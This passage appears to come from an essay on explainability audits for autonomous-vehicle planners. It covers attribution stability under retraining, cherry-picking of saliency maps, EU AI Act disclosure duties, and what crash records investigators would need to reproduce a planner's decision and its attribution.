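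Audits also leave a record of what the developer knew. Suppose a manufacturer's own tests in March show heatmaps concentrated on the brake lights of the car ahead, and in June one of its cars fails to stop behind a vehicle with broken lights. The heatmaps would show that the manufacturer had a reason to test whether the planner relied on brake lights, though they would not prove that it did. An investigator could ask whether the manufacturer ran that test. The heatmaps would be useful evidence even if they turned out to be unfaithful. However, manufacturers might prefer not to compute attributions that could later count against them, unless a regulator requires it.

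The critics mainly object that an audit's conclusion may depend on chance. Caraker and colleagues describe a loan model with two correlated inputs, income and debt-to-income ratio. Retraining the model may change which input SHAP ranks first, and so change the reason a lender gives a rejected applicant. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings like this. They conclude that SHAP-based audits for hidden discrimination are provably unreliable when inputs are correlated.

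None of those datasets is about driving, but retrained trajectory predictors also disagree about which neighbours help. The objection doesn't affect an audit of one fixed planner, but it matters to a regulator approving a vehicle type if the manufacturer releases a retrained model every few weeks. The regulator would need either new attributions after each update or, better, a fixed set of intervention tests that every version must pass.

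Caraker and colleagues also argue that unstable rankings are a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that Article 13 of the EU AI Act obliges developers to disclose. The clause they cite, 13(3)(b)(ii), covers circumstances that affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. A ranking can change after retraining while the model stays just as accurate, so it isn't obvious that the clause applies. Article 13 also doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars. More practically, they suggest that anyone who reports an attribution should state how stable it is.

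Another objection is that a manufacturer can choose among many correctly calculated maps. With three attribution methods, three baselines and four outputs to explain, it could compute 36 maps of the same scene and submit the one that looks most sensible. This would be an effective way to mislead an auditor, since people tend to trust an answer more when the highlighted object makes sense. The simplest protection is for the auditor to fix the method, baseline and output before anyone sees a map, and to ask for control edits along with the result.

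### What a record would need

Someone who wants to check an attribution months after a crash has to reproduce two calculations: the one the vehicle made on the road and the one that produced the attribution. Most of the records that the laws above require would not be enough for either. For the vehicle's own calculation, the record would need:

- the exact model, including its weights and the surrounding software, and not just a version name that could cover several builds;
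- every input the model received, including earlier camera frames, the vehicle's speed and route, the map, and any messages from remote assistants;
- the internal memory that the software carried over from earlier moments, such as the tracks of other road users;
- the random seeds, if the planner samples its trajectories, and the type of processor and numerical precision;
- the outputs at the time, including detections, predicted paths, the plan and the commands sent to the brakes and steering.

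The crashes above show why the less obvious items matter. In San Francisco, a wrong label in the map contributed to the dragging, and a rerun with a corrected map might not have reproduced the fault. In Tempe, the important event was the loss of an object's past positions, which a single frame of sensor data would not contain. In Austin, the record would be misleading without the assistant's answer.

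The record of the attribution would need to include the method's name and software version, the single number it explains and the moment that number refers to. It would also need the baseline or filling-in rule, the definition of the players, the number of samples and their random seeds, and, for Grad-CAM, the layer. An investigator would need the raw values with their signs, not just a coloured picture. The record should also include who chose these settings and whether they did so before or after seeing the results.

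The first check is to rerun the model on the recorded inputs and compare its plan with the logged one. If the plans differ by more than the small variation the hardware causes, something is missing from the record, and an attribution of the rerun would explain a different decision from the one made on the road. If the seeds of a sampling planner are lost, an investigator can only run it many times and report how often it produces a plan like the logged one. Object rankings for one such planner changed substantially between seeds, so a map from a single run would be weak evidence.

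Lack of access can be as much of an obstacle as missing data. In Tempe and San Francisco, investigators depended on the companies to supply the logs and play them back. A manufacturer may reasonably refuse to hand over its planner's weights, but it could deposit a sealed copy with a third party after each software release, or rerun the model in front of investigators with inputs they choose. Investigators could then edit the scene themselves instead of relying on a saliency map the manufacturer made.
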